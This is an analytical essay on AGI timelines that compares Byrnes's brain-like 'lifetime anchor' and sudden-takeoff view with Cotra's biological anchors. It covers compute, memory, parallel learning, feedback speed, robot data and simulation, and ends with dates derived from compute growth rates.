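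Byrnes also expects the change to be sudden, which he calls "foom". He expects a small team working on an obscure method to go from unimpressive results to superintelligence within two years, possibly within a single training run. He estimated that this last stretch would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, the forecast AI 2027 puts the equivalent stretch at millions of person-years.

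His reason is that language models get most of their ability by imitating people, so they become useful early and then improve slowly. A brain-like machine would start with nothing, as AlphaZero did, and have to learn everything for itself. Most of the research would go into getting it to do anything that language models can't. A method good enough to reach human understanding could then go further with a larger network, faster chips and many copies that share what they learn. This argument depends on spare hardware, because without it the team would have to wait for new data centers at each step.

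Paul Christiano has argued that progress would be more gradual, because developers can make up for a machine's weaknesses with more speed, size and copies before it reaches human level. A promising method should therefore produce valuable results well before it produces superintelligence. Byrnes replies that progress can be gradual only if some problem is slow to fix, and he can't think of one that would hold back a machine already doing impressive work. One candidate is the time it takes to gather real experience. Another is that the machine might have dozens of separate weaknesses, each needing its own fix, though Byrnes considers this unlikely because he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core.

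Language models have since made his starting point less secure. In early 2026 he withdrew his prediction that they would plateau, and said he should have predicted instead that they would never match people in certain respects. He said that, if pressed, he would probably have to admit he was surprised by how much they could do. He was wary of reading too much into their programming skills, because companies had spent billions of dollars on specialized training data and practice environments. He also said that he was no expert on the latest models and had not yet installed a coding agent.

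He still thought that language models do worse as tasks get further from their training data, and that they can't spend years building new ideas on top of other new ideas. Most of their knowledge is in parameters that stay fixed during use, and he doubted that notes and a long session could replace them. That is still a limitation, but if language models take over most valuable work anyway, a brain-like algorithm would have to compete with them for chips, and its arrival would change less than he expects.

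### Why has nobody done it already?

Cotra took the fact that no company had already built such a machine as evidence against the lifetime hypothesis. The hypothesis also implied that annual economic growth could jump from about 3% to 30% without passing through intermediate rates. She concluded that either the market had badly mispriced AI research or the hypothesis was probably wrong.

She reduced the probability of low compute requirements by an amount that grew evenly with each order of magnitude, from no reduction at 10^27 FLOP to half at 10^25 and all of it at 10^23. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime distribution and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. The short-horizon network hypothesis lost about 10%, and the others lost less than 5%. When she later assigned the weights, she described the reduction for the lifetime hypothesis as almost a factor of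 two, which is more than a 30% loss.

Byrnes replies that people can't use an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. He is right that the market argument is much weaker against an undiscovered algorithm than against a known one. If someone repeated Cotra's cut today, starting from the largest known training run, it would rule out every requirement below 5 × 10^26 FLOP, including the lifetime anchor, even though nobody has tried the kind of algorithm Byrnes has in mind.

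The two are also partly answering different questions, since Cotra's estimate covered only the algorithms of 2020 and ones that researchers could develop within a few years. She accepted that later discoveries might lower the requirement below 10^23 FLOP. The remaining dispute is about how likely a sudden, very large drop is.

Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs are rare in fields where a lot of money is at stake. He lists a few inventions that people could have made much earlier, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and an unusually shaped baseball bat that caught on in 2025, but none of these had thousands of well-paid researchers looking for it. His more relevant example is the nuclear chain reaction, which first required advances in physics. A brain-like algorithm might also require some missing piece of theory.

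In 2025 he also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that nobody had solved despite a million-dollar prize. A large reward can go unclaimed for a long time simply because the problem is hard. He expected language models to help find the new algorithm only the way search engines and software libraries help researchers. That looks doubtful now that language models have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. If they contribute as much to research on learning, the companies with the best models and the most chips will be more likely to find the algorithm than a small team.

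Falling costs are another reason the algorithm might be found now when it wasn't before. A decade ago, very few organizations could have paid for one experiment with a lifetime's compute. Today such an experiment costs about as much as employing a few engineers for a year or two, so many more people can test an unusual idea at full scale.

### Does memory run out before FLOP?

Memory also limits how many copies of an AGI could run at once. If each copy needs one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, it takes up 100 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing one copy would take 1,250 chips, although two or three would provide enough FLOP/s to run it at human speed. If Colossus 2 has 80 gigabytes for each H100-equivalent, it could hold only about 1,200 separate copies, although it has enough FLOP/s to run 590,000.

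Companies that run language models mostly avoid this problem by serving many users with one set of parameters, so a chip can use each parameter it reads from memory for many users at once. Machines that learn from their own experience would each change their own parameters, so they couldn't share them as easily. They might store only their differences from a common original, or regularly merge what they had learned. Without a method like these, the memory limit would be tightest for the kind of learner that the lifetime anchor describes.

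Cannell raised the memory objection against Byrnes, estimating that training would take about 1,000 graphics cards instead of one. In 2021, Byrnes had thought that about 400 chips would provide roughly the right amount of memory. Two years later he argued that an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on a single RTX 4090. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

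He estimated 10 gigabytes by comparing the brain with language models. He guessed that a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a 2022 language model, about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold 10^11 bits, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. One reason for so much redundancy could be that synapses calculate as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand calculations might need a thousand synapses. Another could be that the brain has to learn to detect edges separately in each small part of the visual field, while an artificial network can learn this once and apply it everywhere.

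Cannell replied that a compact description of a circuit is seldom efficient to run. He thinks the brain uses a large network with few connections active at a time, while a language model stores similar knowledge in a small network and uses the whole network at every step. If so, a machine with a small memory would need more FLOP. Byrnes objected that the brain should then do more thinking per FLOP than GPT-3, but he roughly estimated that it does about a tenth as much.

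Neither side has good evidence for how much storage a machine as capable as a person would need. Byrnes's figure assumes that a 2022 language model already held about as much linguistic and general knowledge as the corresponding parts of a brain, which is much of what he was trying to show. Meta's Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, 14 times his figure for the whole brain, though the information in its parameters may fit in far less space. At Byrnes's 10 gigabytes per copy, Colossus 2 could again run as many copies as its FLOP/s allowed.

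Graphics chips reach their advertised speeds by multiplying large, full grids of numbers, but most pairs of neurons aren't connected, so a full grid of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros. Cannell estimated that running the brain this way would take about 10^17 FLOP/s, which would reduce the number of copies on Colossus 2 to about 5,900. A better program might skip the zeros, but it would then probably run at much less than the chip's peak speed.

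H100-equivalents are therefore only a rough measure of the surplus. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which, according to its *Our latest work*, compares chips on memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as FLOP/s. A measure like that would give a better estimate of how many brain-like machines a data center could run.

### The cost of finding the algorithm

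An estimate based on one successful training run also leaves out the unsuccessful ones. Byrnes thought researchers would need as few as one or two full runs, plus many smaller experiments. He believed OpenAI had trained the full-sized GPT-3 only once, after choosing its settings from smaller tests. Researchers can also often repair a run that goes wrong instead of starting again.

That worked for GPT-3 because OpenAI already had a method that improved predictably with size. An unfamiliar learning algorithm may behave differently at a small scale, and if its main advantage is learning well over many years, short tests might not show it. Researchers would then need many full-length runs. At 10^24 FLOP each, one percent of Colossus 2's capacity would be enough for 186 runs a year. But if early versions needed 10^27 FLOP, the entire site could do only about 19 a year.

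Early versions would probably use compute inefficiently. Byrnes noted that deep learning took about seven years to become an industrial technology, from AlexNet's success in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019, with standard software and specialized chips arriving in between. He guessed that a brain-like algorithm would take three to six years, since much of the hardware, money and expertise would carry over.

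His 2025 prediction of two years at most seems to contradict this, but by then he expected researchers to make the algorithm efficient earlier, while it still looked irrelevant to AGI, because nobody would wait a year for a training run if a few months of programming could shorten it. That is plausible for the simplest improvements. But the specialized software and chips for deep learning mostly came after AlexNet had shown that the method worked, and investors may again wait for a clear success before paying for such engineering.

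If they do, inefficiency would only delay the overhang. Colossus 2 could run 590 copies of a first version that needed 10^18 FLOP/s, and making the software a thousand times more efficient would raise that to 590,000 on the same chips. Other people would have perhaps a few years of warning, during which the machine clearly worked but was too expensive to copy in large numbers.

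## How long would it take to gather a lifetime of experience?

Colossus 2 can do a human lifetime's computation in 28 minutes, but a machine that learns from experience also has to gather the experience. People gather theirs in sequence, and what a 20-year-old tries depends on what happened at 19. More chips don't necessarily shorten that sequence.

The time needed to gather a lifetime of experience depends on how fast the machine can process experience in sequence, how much it can learn from copies gathering experience in parallel, and how quickly the world responds to its actions. It might take a few months if most of the experience can come from recordings and simulations, but it could take as long as it takes a person if the machine has to act in the real world and wait for each result before trying the next thing.

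### How much faster than real time could a machine learn?

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes uses AlphaStar as an example. DeepMind trained it with 10^23 FLOP in 14 days, so 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days at the same rate. If those 140 days gave a machine 30 years of experience, it would gain about 80 seconds of experience for every second of real time.

The essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts AlphaStar's training at 44 days, which would lower the speed to about 25 times real time. Newer chips would raise the speed. Four hundred H100s at 40% utilization do 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is 160 times the brain's assumed speed and enough to get through 32 years of experience in 73 days.

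All these figures assume that the work divides well among the chips. AlphaStar's work did, because different machines could play different games. For one continuous life, each chip would have to run a different part of the same network and keep exchanging signals with the others, so communication might limit the speed before computation did.

AI Impacts, a research group, estimated that a brain passes between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 signals a second along its connections. The best supercomputer of 2021 reached about 10^14 a second on a benchmark of this kind of communication. By that comparison, it could run a brain at between a sixth and six times its real speed.

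Byrnes argued that most of these signals would never leave a chip. If 400 chips divided up a brain's volume, each would cover a cube 13.5 millimeters on a side, and most of the brain's connections are shorter than that. He counted the signals on long fibers and on short ones that cross between cubes, and got between 8 × 10^9 and 1.6 × 10^11 per second, less than a thousandth of the total. At the higher figure, chips that could exchange 10^14 signals per second would run the brain at about 600 times real time. Another count of fibers, from three small samples of brain tissue, was 17 times higher, which would lower the speed to about 40 times real time.

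Byrnes said he was no expert on parallel computing, and the estimate is very rough. But even at 40 times real time, 32 years of experience would take only about ten months.

Ordinary training has a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that when a run of fixed length uses more chips, more data has to move each second, both within and between chips. Developers have still gone from 8 chips for the first transformer in 2017, which took 12 hours to train, to about 16,000 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about two months. They did this partly by having different chips process different examples at the same time, which only helps if the model can make good use of that many examples at once.

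### Learning from many copies at once

Each time it updates a network, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the parameters, and applies the average change. This average is mostly noise when the batch is small and becomes more accurate as the batch grows, until adding more examples hardly improves it.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the transition with a number called the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, it is the variance of the changes that individual examples suggest, divided by the squared size of their average. If N is the noise scale and B is the number of examples in a batch, then:

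Progress per update = maximum progress ÷ (1 + N/B)

A batch of size N gives half the maximum progress. A batch of 10N gives 91% and a batch of 100N gives 99%, so going from 10N to 100N takes ten times as much experience for 9% more progress.

The useful batch size varies widely, from about 20 for a simple network that compresses images of house numbers to over 10 million observations for OpenAI's Dota 2 program. McCandlish and colleagues expected it to be larger when rewards are rare or delayed, so an AGI that learns difficult tasks might be able to use a lot of parallel experience.

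The noise scale is a better guide to the shape of this curve than to the exact batch size. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the useful batch size directly by continuing the same training run with batches of different sizes. The useful size started near zero, grew quickly and leveled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. At the reading speed Cotra assumed, 17 million tokens is about two months of nonstop reading. A machine that took in 32 years of experience in batches of that size would make only about 190 updates.

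That is a serious problem for a machine with just one lifetime of experience to learn from. McCandlish and colleagues' model implies a trade-off between the number of updates and the amount of experience:

(updates ÷ minimum updates − 1) × (experience ÷ minimum experience − 1) = 1

A learner that uses only 10% more experience than the minimum needs 11 times the minimum number of updates, and vice versa. Language models can be trained quickly partly because their developers have so much text that they can use it inefficiently.

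Consistent with this, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that when a model goes over a limited amount of text many times, it does best with smaller batches than developers normally use. In one example with a billion tokens of text, a small batch on fewer chips beat a large batch on more chips even under a deadline.

Ten thousand robots working at the same time would gather 10^9 seconds of experience in 28 hours, but none of them would act with the knowledge a learner has at age 20. If they pooled what they had learned every 10 seconds, their shared network would get 10,000 updates. But they could try an hour-long task and learn from the result only 28 times in a row, and they wouldn't have time to finish a task that takes a week.

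Parallel experience can work well for reinforcement learning in simulation when the tasks are short. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues trained an agent in more than a million copies of a two-dimensional physics world (*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, 2026). The agent kept improving for a trillion steps in total, while agents with standard settings stalled before ten billion. Each copy ran for at most about a million of those trillion steps.

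More copies don't always help, though. In *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adding copies of a simulated robot sped up its training to stack cubes only up to about 1,024 copies. All the copies restarted at the same moment, so the data in each batch came from the same stage of the task. When the copies restarted at different times, training kept getting faster beyond 6,000 copies. To do something similar with a whole lifetime, researchers would have to start copies at different ages, and they couldn't start one at age 20 until another had reached that age.

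Byrnes considered whether copies of a model could divide up a childhood. Ten copies with the abilities of an eight-year-old might spend an hour on different things, such as reading about trucks, watching a baking program or building a sandcastle in virtual reality, and everything they learned would then be merged into one model. Machine learning already combines lessons from many examples in this way. The brain provides little evidence about whether its own algorithm would allow such merging because, as a commenter replied to Byrnes, animals can't split and merge themselves.

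Byrnes was cautiously optimistic about parallel learning, but thought some things have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before exponentiation. He didn't know how much learning in parallel could shorten the 30 years. It would probably save much more time on unrelated facts and skills than on lessons that each depend on the last.

### How quickly does feedback arrive?

DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 10,400 updates to become good at competition mathematics by trial and error. The table shows how long 10,000 updates would take if each update had to wait for one attempt to finish, no matter how many attempts ran in parallel. The times for language models are based on an assumed writing speed of 100 tokens a second.

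| Activity | Time for one attempt | 10,000 attempts in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Robot folds a box | 12 seconds | 33 hours |
| Model solves a competition problem (20,000 tokens) | 3 minutes | 23 days |
| Model does a long programming task (1 million tokens) | 2.8 hours | 3 years |
| Laboratory grows bacteria for a day | 1 day | 27 years |
| Laboratory follows mice through their lives | about 2 years | 20,000 years |
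| Founder finds out whether a company succeeds | 10 years | 100,000 years |

Mathematics and programming give the fastest feedback relative to their difficulty, but long attempts slow training down even in these fields. Ord guesses that a model would need a million tokens for a programming task that takes a person about an hour and a half. A task that takes a person a week would take the model much longer than that one. Developers can save time by training on results from slightly older versions of the model while new attempts are still running. Faster chips also help, because most of the wait is for the model to run.

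Faster chips help much less in a laboratory. An AI system could design cell experiments in seconds and run thousands at once, but the cells still take time to grow, so the system has to wait whenever one experiment depends on the result of the last.

The 100,000-year figure for business mainly shows that nobody learns business from final results alone. A founder who starts five companies in a career gets five such results. Founders also learn from customers' complaints, monthly sales and other people's mistakes, and a machine would have to do the same.

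Sutton's temporal-difference learning rewards an agent when its predicted chance of success rises, so an agent working on a ten-year task could get feedback daily instead of waiting for the result. But it can check its predictions only as fast as real outcomes arrive. If it optimizes a poor prediction, it learns to raise its predicted chance of success without necessarily raising its actual chance.

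### How long is a training run worth continuing?

A company could, in principle, let a machine learn in real time for 32 years. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains why this would usually be a mistake. A competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and may finish first.

Suppose a developer wants as much compute as possible by some deadline. Waiting improves what the money will buy, but leaves less time to use it. If computation per dollar grows at a steady rate g, the best length for the run is:

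Length = 1 ÷ g

If only hardware improves, at 0.281 a year, that gives 3.6 years. Adding algorithmic progress of 0.541 a year shortens it to 1.2 years. Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with faster algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, and got 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It also found that training times for leading language models had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, a rate that would bring them to this limit around May 2027.

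A machine would have to learn at about 45 times real time to fit 32 years of experience into 8.6 months. Byrnes's estimate of 80 times is fast enough, but 25 times would be too slow.

Developers may not choose the length of their training runs this way. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* compares the model with past runs and finds that their lengths fit all but the shortest of its limits, but do not support its account of how developers choose them.

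The argument also changes if the machine spends most of its time waiting for the world to respond. Better chips then save little time, so there is less reason to delay training until they arrive. Better algorithms still matter if they reduce the experience a machine needs. If that amount fell to a third each year, the same formula would limit the run to about 11 months. But an algorithm that saves computation doesn't necessarily save experience. The argument changes again if an agent does paid work while it learns, because its owner benefits long before training ends.

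### Can recordings replace acting?

A machine can process recorded experience much faster than people lived it. NVIDIA says its software can process 20 million hours of video for training in two weeks, or about 60,000 times real time. This only prepares the data, and training on it would take longer, but nobody has to repeat the recorded activities.

Robotics is the best test of how far this goes, because robots can't learn their movements from text. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, points out that no public stock of robot data compares with the text on the internet. The traditional way to collect robot data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task. Every hour of data requires a robot and an operator, and operators often can't feel what the robot is touching.

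Companies have therefore started to record people instead. Physical Intelligence trained its π0 model on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, according to 量子位's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026), in one of the largest robot-learning experiments of its time. The robotics company Generalist used 27 times as much for the model in its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, and nearly doubled that for its next model, GEN-1. Xiaomi (2026) combined recordings from handheld devices with a much smaller amount of robot data. 中财网's *Dyna-2验证百万小时定律 具身智能机器人加速落地* (2026) reports that Dyna Robotics used a million hours of first-person video, and *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026) describes a collection of the same size.

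| Model or collection | Hours | Main source | Lifetimes of 10^9 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 10,000 | Robots | 0.04 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 107,000 | Handheld devices, with 7,200 hours from robots | 0.4 |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | People wearing recording devices | 1 |
| GEN-1 | 500,000 | People wearing recording devices | 1.8 |
| DYNA-2 | 1 million | Video of people | 3.6 |
| NVIDIA's Human-1M | 1 million | Video of people, with head and hand tracking | 3.6 |

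Several companies therefore already have a lifetime's worth of physical experience, if experience is measured in seconds. The time needed to collect a million hours by teleoperation depends on the size of the fleet. O'Shei says it would take decades, but 500 operators each working 2,000 hours a year could do it in one year, so the main obstacle is cost.

More of this data helps. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that, with up to 20,000 hours of human video, a model's error in predicting hand movements fell by about the same amount each time the data doubled. Lower error was closely associated with better performance on real robots. DYNA-2 improved on every measure as its data grew from a thousand to a million hours, and reached 90% success at turning a key in a lockbox only with the full million.

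Hours are a crude measure of experience, however. At an industry meeting covered in 虎嗅网's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), Peng Pai of the robotics company Coowa said that a model may learn almost nothing from 100 kilometers on an empty road, while one plastic bag at a busy market junction may reveal an important weakness. A child's billion seconds also include a lot of repetition, but the child can go and look at whatever is confusing, while a recording contains only what somebody else chose to do.

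Recordings of people also leave out the forces on a robot's joints and what its hands would sense. Generalist filled this gap with about one hour of robot data per task. GEN-1 then succeeded 99% of the time on average at tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pretraining. It folded boxes faster than in its demonstrations, partly because it learned from its own attempts as well.

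This is close to what Byrnes expected. He thought programmers could train an AGI mostly on videos, books and virtual worlds, then add a comparatively small amount of real practice. GEN-1's results support this view for tasks that take seconds or minutes and have an obvious goal. Generalist says the model can't reach this success rate on every task it has tried. None of the tasks requires knowledge that takes a person years to build up.

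Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, also used human video to help robots learn from their own mistakes. After a failure, models trained partly on the video suggest other actions and predict which would have worked best. The robot learns more from each failure this way, so it needs fewer of them. The method raised the success rate from 40% to 81% across seven real-world tasks without human help.

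### Can simulation replace the world?

In a simulator, a machine can learn from the consequences of its own actions without waiting for a real robot to carry them out. Engineers already train robots to walk in simulation and then transfer the skill to real machines. But more realistic simulators are slower. In *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), one chip running 8,192 copies of a cart balancing a pole simulated 2 million steps a second. When the task was to push soft objects, the chip simulated only 8,860 steps a second, and running more than about 512 copies added little speed.

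That works out to about 250 steps a second for each cart and 17 for each soft object. If a robot acts 20 times a second, each copy of the soft-object world runs slightly slower than real time. Hundreds of copies still provide a lot of experience, but a single long life in that world would take longer than in reality. Running fewer copies would probably speed up each one but reduce the total experience.

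One solution is to train a neural network to imitate the simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Energy Consumption in Smart Grid Systems* (2026) does this for a power grid. The original simulator solves equations step by step, while the network can process many situations at once and generates experience orders of magnitude faster.

The machine can also learn a simulator from recordings, as Dreamer 4 did for Minecraft. For the physical world, NVIDIA's DreamDojo learned to predict video from 44,000 hours of human activity, according to VentureBeat. *DreamDojo World Model Trains Robots from 44,000 Hours of Human Video* reports that a faster version runs at 10 frames a second for over a minute. That version is useful for planning a short movement, but it doesn't run faster than real time, and a minute is a very small part of a lifetime.

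Simulation is the only way to repeat evolution. To get through 600 million years in one year, the simulated world would have to run 600 million times faster than the real one, however many FLOP that took. If the search needed a billion generations in sequence, each could last only about a thirtieth of a second. A larger population wouldn't solve this, because each generation can't begin until the previous one has reproduced.

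A more efficient search could use far fewer generations, but testing whether an agent learns well over a long life also takes time. If researchers needed 10,000 rounds of training and each agent had to live for one subjective year per round, the agents would have to run at about 13,000 times real time to finish in nine months, which is far faster than the soft-object simulator runs.

### Do most skills need real practice?

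Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that they do, and that better sample efficiency won't change this. For most work, AI companies have plenty of text about the task but no record of anyone doing it. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. If the relevant data doesn't exist, learning 1,000 times more from each example doesn't help.

Reed thinks simulation can't supply the missing data either, mainly because the data depends on people's choices. Nobody knows exactly what customers will want from a new product until they have a chance to buy it. An AI system confined to a data center would also have trouble telling whether it was improving. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. He concludes that AI will become superhuman at most work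 only after companies have deployed it widely and learned from the results.

Reed is probably right that some real practice is necessary, especially where success depends on what other people do. How much is necessary depends on sample efficiency, because practicing a job generates the missing data and a more efficient learner needs less of it. About an hour of robot data was enough for GEN-1 to learn a new task because it had already learned so much from recordings.

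Many copies can also practice at the same time. If 590,000 copies worked in different offices for a day, they would gather about 1,600 years of experience. They would learn quickly about common problems whose results appear the same day, provided that their developers could combine what they learned and had permission to use the data, but it would take them much longer to learn whether a ten-year investment had been wise.

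Reed responds to the idea of a machine that learns quickly on the job by arguing that its designers would need a wide range of real problems to tell whether its learning algorithm was good. Designers can use unfamiliar games, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, to test learning over minutes without access to a workplace. Testing whether a machine can learn a profession over several years is much harder, because trying a few versions that fail could take a decade unless performance in the early months reliably predicts later performance.

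## What dates follow from each anchor?

The lifetime anchor gives no date, because companies already have enough compute and lack only the learning algorithm. The evolution anchor gives about 2040 if effective compute keeps growing as fast as it has since 2020, or 2052 at a slower rate. But the last years of that growth would take implausible amounts of money and electricity. Cotra's middle estimates, which get most of the weight in her forecast, mostly fall in the 2030s.

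### Turning a requirement into a date

Compute grows by multiplication, so the simplest method measures the distance to a requirement in orders of magnitude and divides by the number gained each year:

Years to wait = (log10 of the requirement − log10 of today's compute) ÷ yearly growth in orders of magnitude

If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it increases by 0.56 orders of magnitude annually. At 10.7-fold growth, it increases by 1.03. A requirement 1,000 times larger than today's largest training run is therefore 5.4 years away at the slower rate and 2.9 years away at the faster rate.

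The growth can be measured in training compute alone or in effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms. Learning to train the same model with a third of the FLOP helps as much as tripling the available FLOP.

A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only one or two years, but an error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait.

### What the 2020 forecast got wrong

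Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2052, though *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives it as 2050 and Astral Codex Ten gives it as 2053. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

Her forecast had a separate curve for each hypothesis. She expected better algorithms to lower each requirement at its own pace, with a limit on the total improvement:

| Hypothesis | Median requirement in 2020 | Time to halve | Median requirement by 2100 |
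|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 3.5 years | 10^26 FLOP |
| Short-horizon network | 10^31 FLOP | 3 years | 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 3 years | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 2 years | 3 × 10^31 FLOP |
| Long-horizon network | 10^38 FLOP | 2 years | 10^34 FLOP |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 2 years | 10^36 FLOP |

Those halving times amount to improvements of 22% to 41% a year. Together with cheaper hardware and higher spending, they gave growth in effective compute of about 3.6-fold a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, the real rate turned out to be 10.7-fold, with hardware and spending contributing a factor of 3.6 and algorithms a factor of 3.0. (It is a coincidence that 3.6 appears twice.)

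About three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, came from the assumption about algorithmic progress. Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of how much compute it took to match AlexNet, the image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimize for a goal nobody has reached, and because transformative AI might require separate advances in several skills.

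Without that adjustment, she would have assumed growth of about 1.7-fold a year from algorithms, still far below 3.0. The larger problem was the choice of AlexNet. Astral Codex Ten explains that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements. The most capable models had more room for improvement.

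Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, one of her critics, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also objected that she used single values instead of ranges for important growth rates, which made the forecast too confident. Her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

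Cotra's limits on improvement may also have been too strict. She allowed only two orders of magnitude over the whole century for the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, but threefold progress each year for six years multiplies to about 730, or 2.9 orders of magnitude. The comparison is imperfect because the threefold rate comes from existing models, but it suggests that the limits should be looser for networks that learn as those models do.

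### Davidson's successor model

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a new version of the forecast in 2023 that includes AI's contribution to further AI progress. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, that increase would take about seven years. The median in his model is three years, because useful AI attracts more investment and does some of the research.

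Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043. Astral Codex Ten reports that when John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into the model in 2025, the date moved to 2030.

But growth rates account for only part of that change. Crox also estimated that the models of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, a higher starting point means full automation is closer, so this estimate lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. The online version of the model originally gave 2040. Faster growth alone moved that to late 2034, the lower requirement alone to 2032, and both together to late 2028. Crox's average across more and less optimistic scenarios was 2030.

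The growth rates come from several years of data, but the 2.5% is a judgement supported only by indirect evidence. The corrected model therefore gives good reason to move the date from the 2040s to the mid-2030s, but weaker reason to move it to 2030.

### Dates from the largest training run

The calculation can now start from a higher estimate than the 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4. Bhatia (2026), in *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at almost 10^27 operations, over 50 million times as many as GPT-1 took in 2018. According to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), this figure is based on Epoch AI's estimates, but Epoch AI's own summary of its findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run.

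OpenAI doesn't publish the figure, but an error of a factor of two in the estimate would move the dates below by only three to seven months.

| Requirement | Wait at 10.7-fold a year | Wait at 3.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, biological count (10^24 FLOP) | Passed in 2021 | Passed in 2021 |
| Lifetime, Cotra's median (10^27 FLOP) | Reached about now | Reached about now |
| Lifetime, after her market adjustment (10^28 FLOP) | 1 year (2027) | 2 years (2028) |
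| Short-horizon network (10^31 FLOP) | 4 years (2030) | 7 years (2034) |
| Genome (3 × 10^33 FLOP) | 6 years (2033) | 12 years (2038) |
| Medium-horizon network (3 × 10^34 FLOP) | 7 years (2034) | 13 years (2040) |
| Long-horizon network (10^38 FLOP) | 11 years (2037) | 20 years (2046) |
| Evolution (10^41 FLOP) | 14 years (2040) | 25 years (2052) |

The slower column applies Cotra's growth rate from today's starting point. It also shows the dates that would follow if training compute kept growing at its recent rate but algorithms stopped improving.

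The table includes only future improvements in algorithms. Cotra stated her network requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms, so the 730-fold improvement since then should arguably count too. Including it would raise today's effective compute to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP and make the dates in the faster column almost three years earlier. Effective compute would then reach the medium-horizon network's requirement in 2031. The adjustment makes less sense for evolution, because 10^41 FLOP is an estimate of the compute nature used, which doesn't depend on 2020 algorithms.

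Whether growth will continue at these rates is a separate question. Epoch AI's data and Bhatia's figures give several recent rates:

| What is growing | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models since 2020 | 5 (range 4 to 6) |
| Training compute from GPT-4 (2023) to GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 3 |
| Capacity of the largest AI data center since August 2024 | 3.3 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 |
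| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 |
| Total capacity of AI chips, over the past year | 2.6 |

Most of these are close to or below 3.6. The record for a single run has grown even more slowly, doubling in the 14 months between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, although companies may have larger undisclosed runs.

Longer training runs and higher spending will probably contribute less to growth. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that contribution to end around 2027, though developers could compensate by using more chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. If that spending quadrupled every year, it would reach $2.6 trillion a year by late 2029, about 2% of the world's economic output. The faster column is therefore plausible for the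 next few years but increasingly optimistic after 2030.

### Why the evolution dates are not forecasts

An H100 chip draws about 700 watts and does at most 10^15 FLOP/s, or 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take 7 × 10^28 joules. The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 1.1 × 10^20 joules:

7 × 10^28 joules ÷ 1.1 × 10^20 joules a year ≈ 650 million years

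Running the evolution anchor's computation on H100s would use roughly 600 million years of the world's electricity, which is slightly longer than animals have had nervous systems. Newer chips do several times more computation per joule, but the total would still be above 100 million years. Even a conventional computer at the physical limit Carlsmith described, about 250 million times as efficient as an H100, would use two and a half years of the world's electricity.

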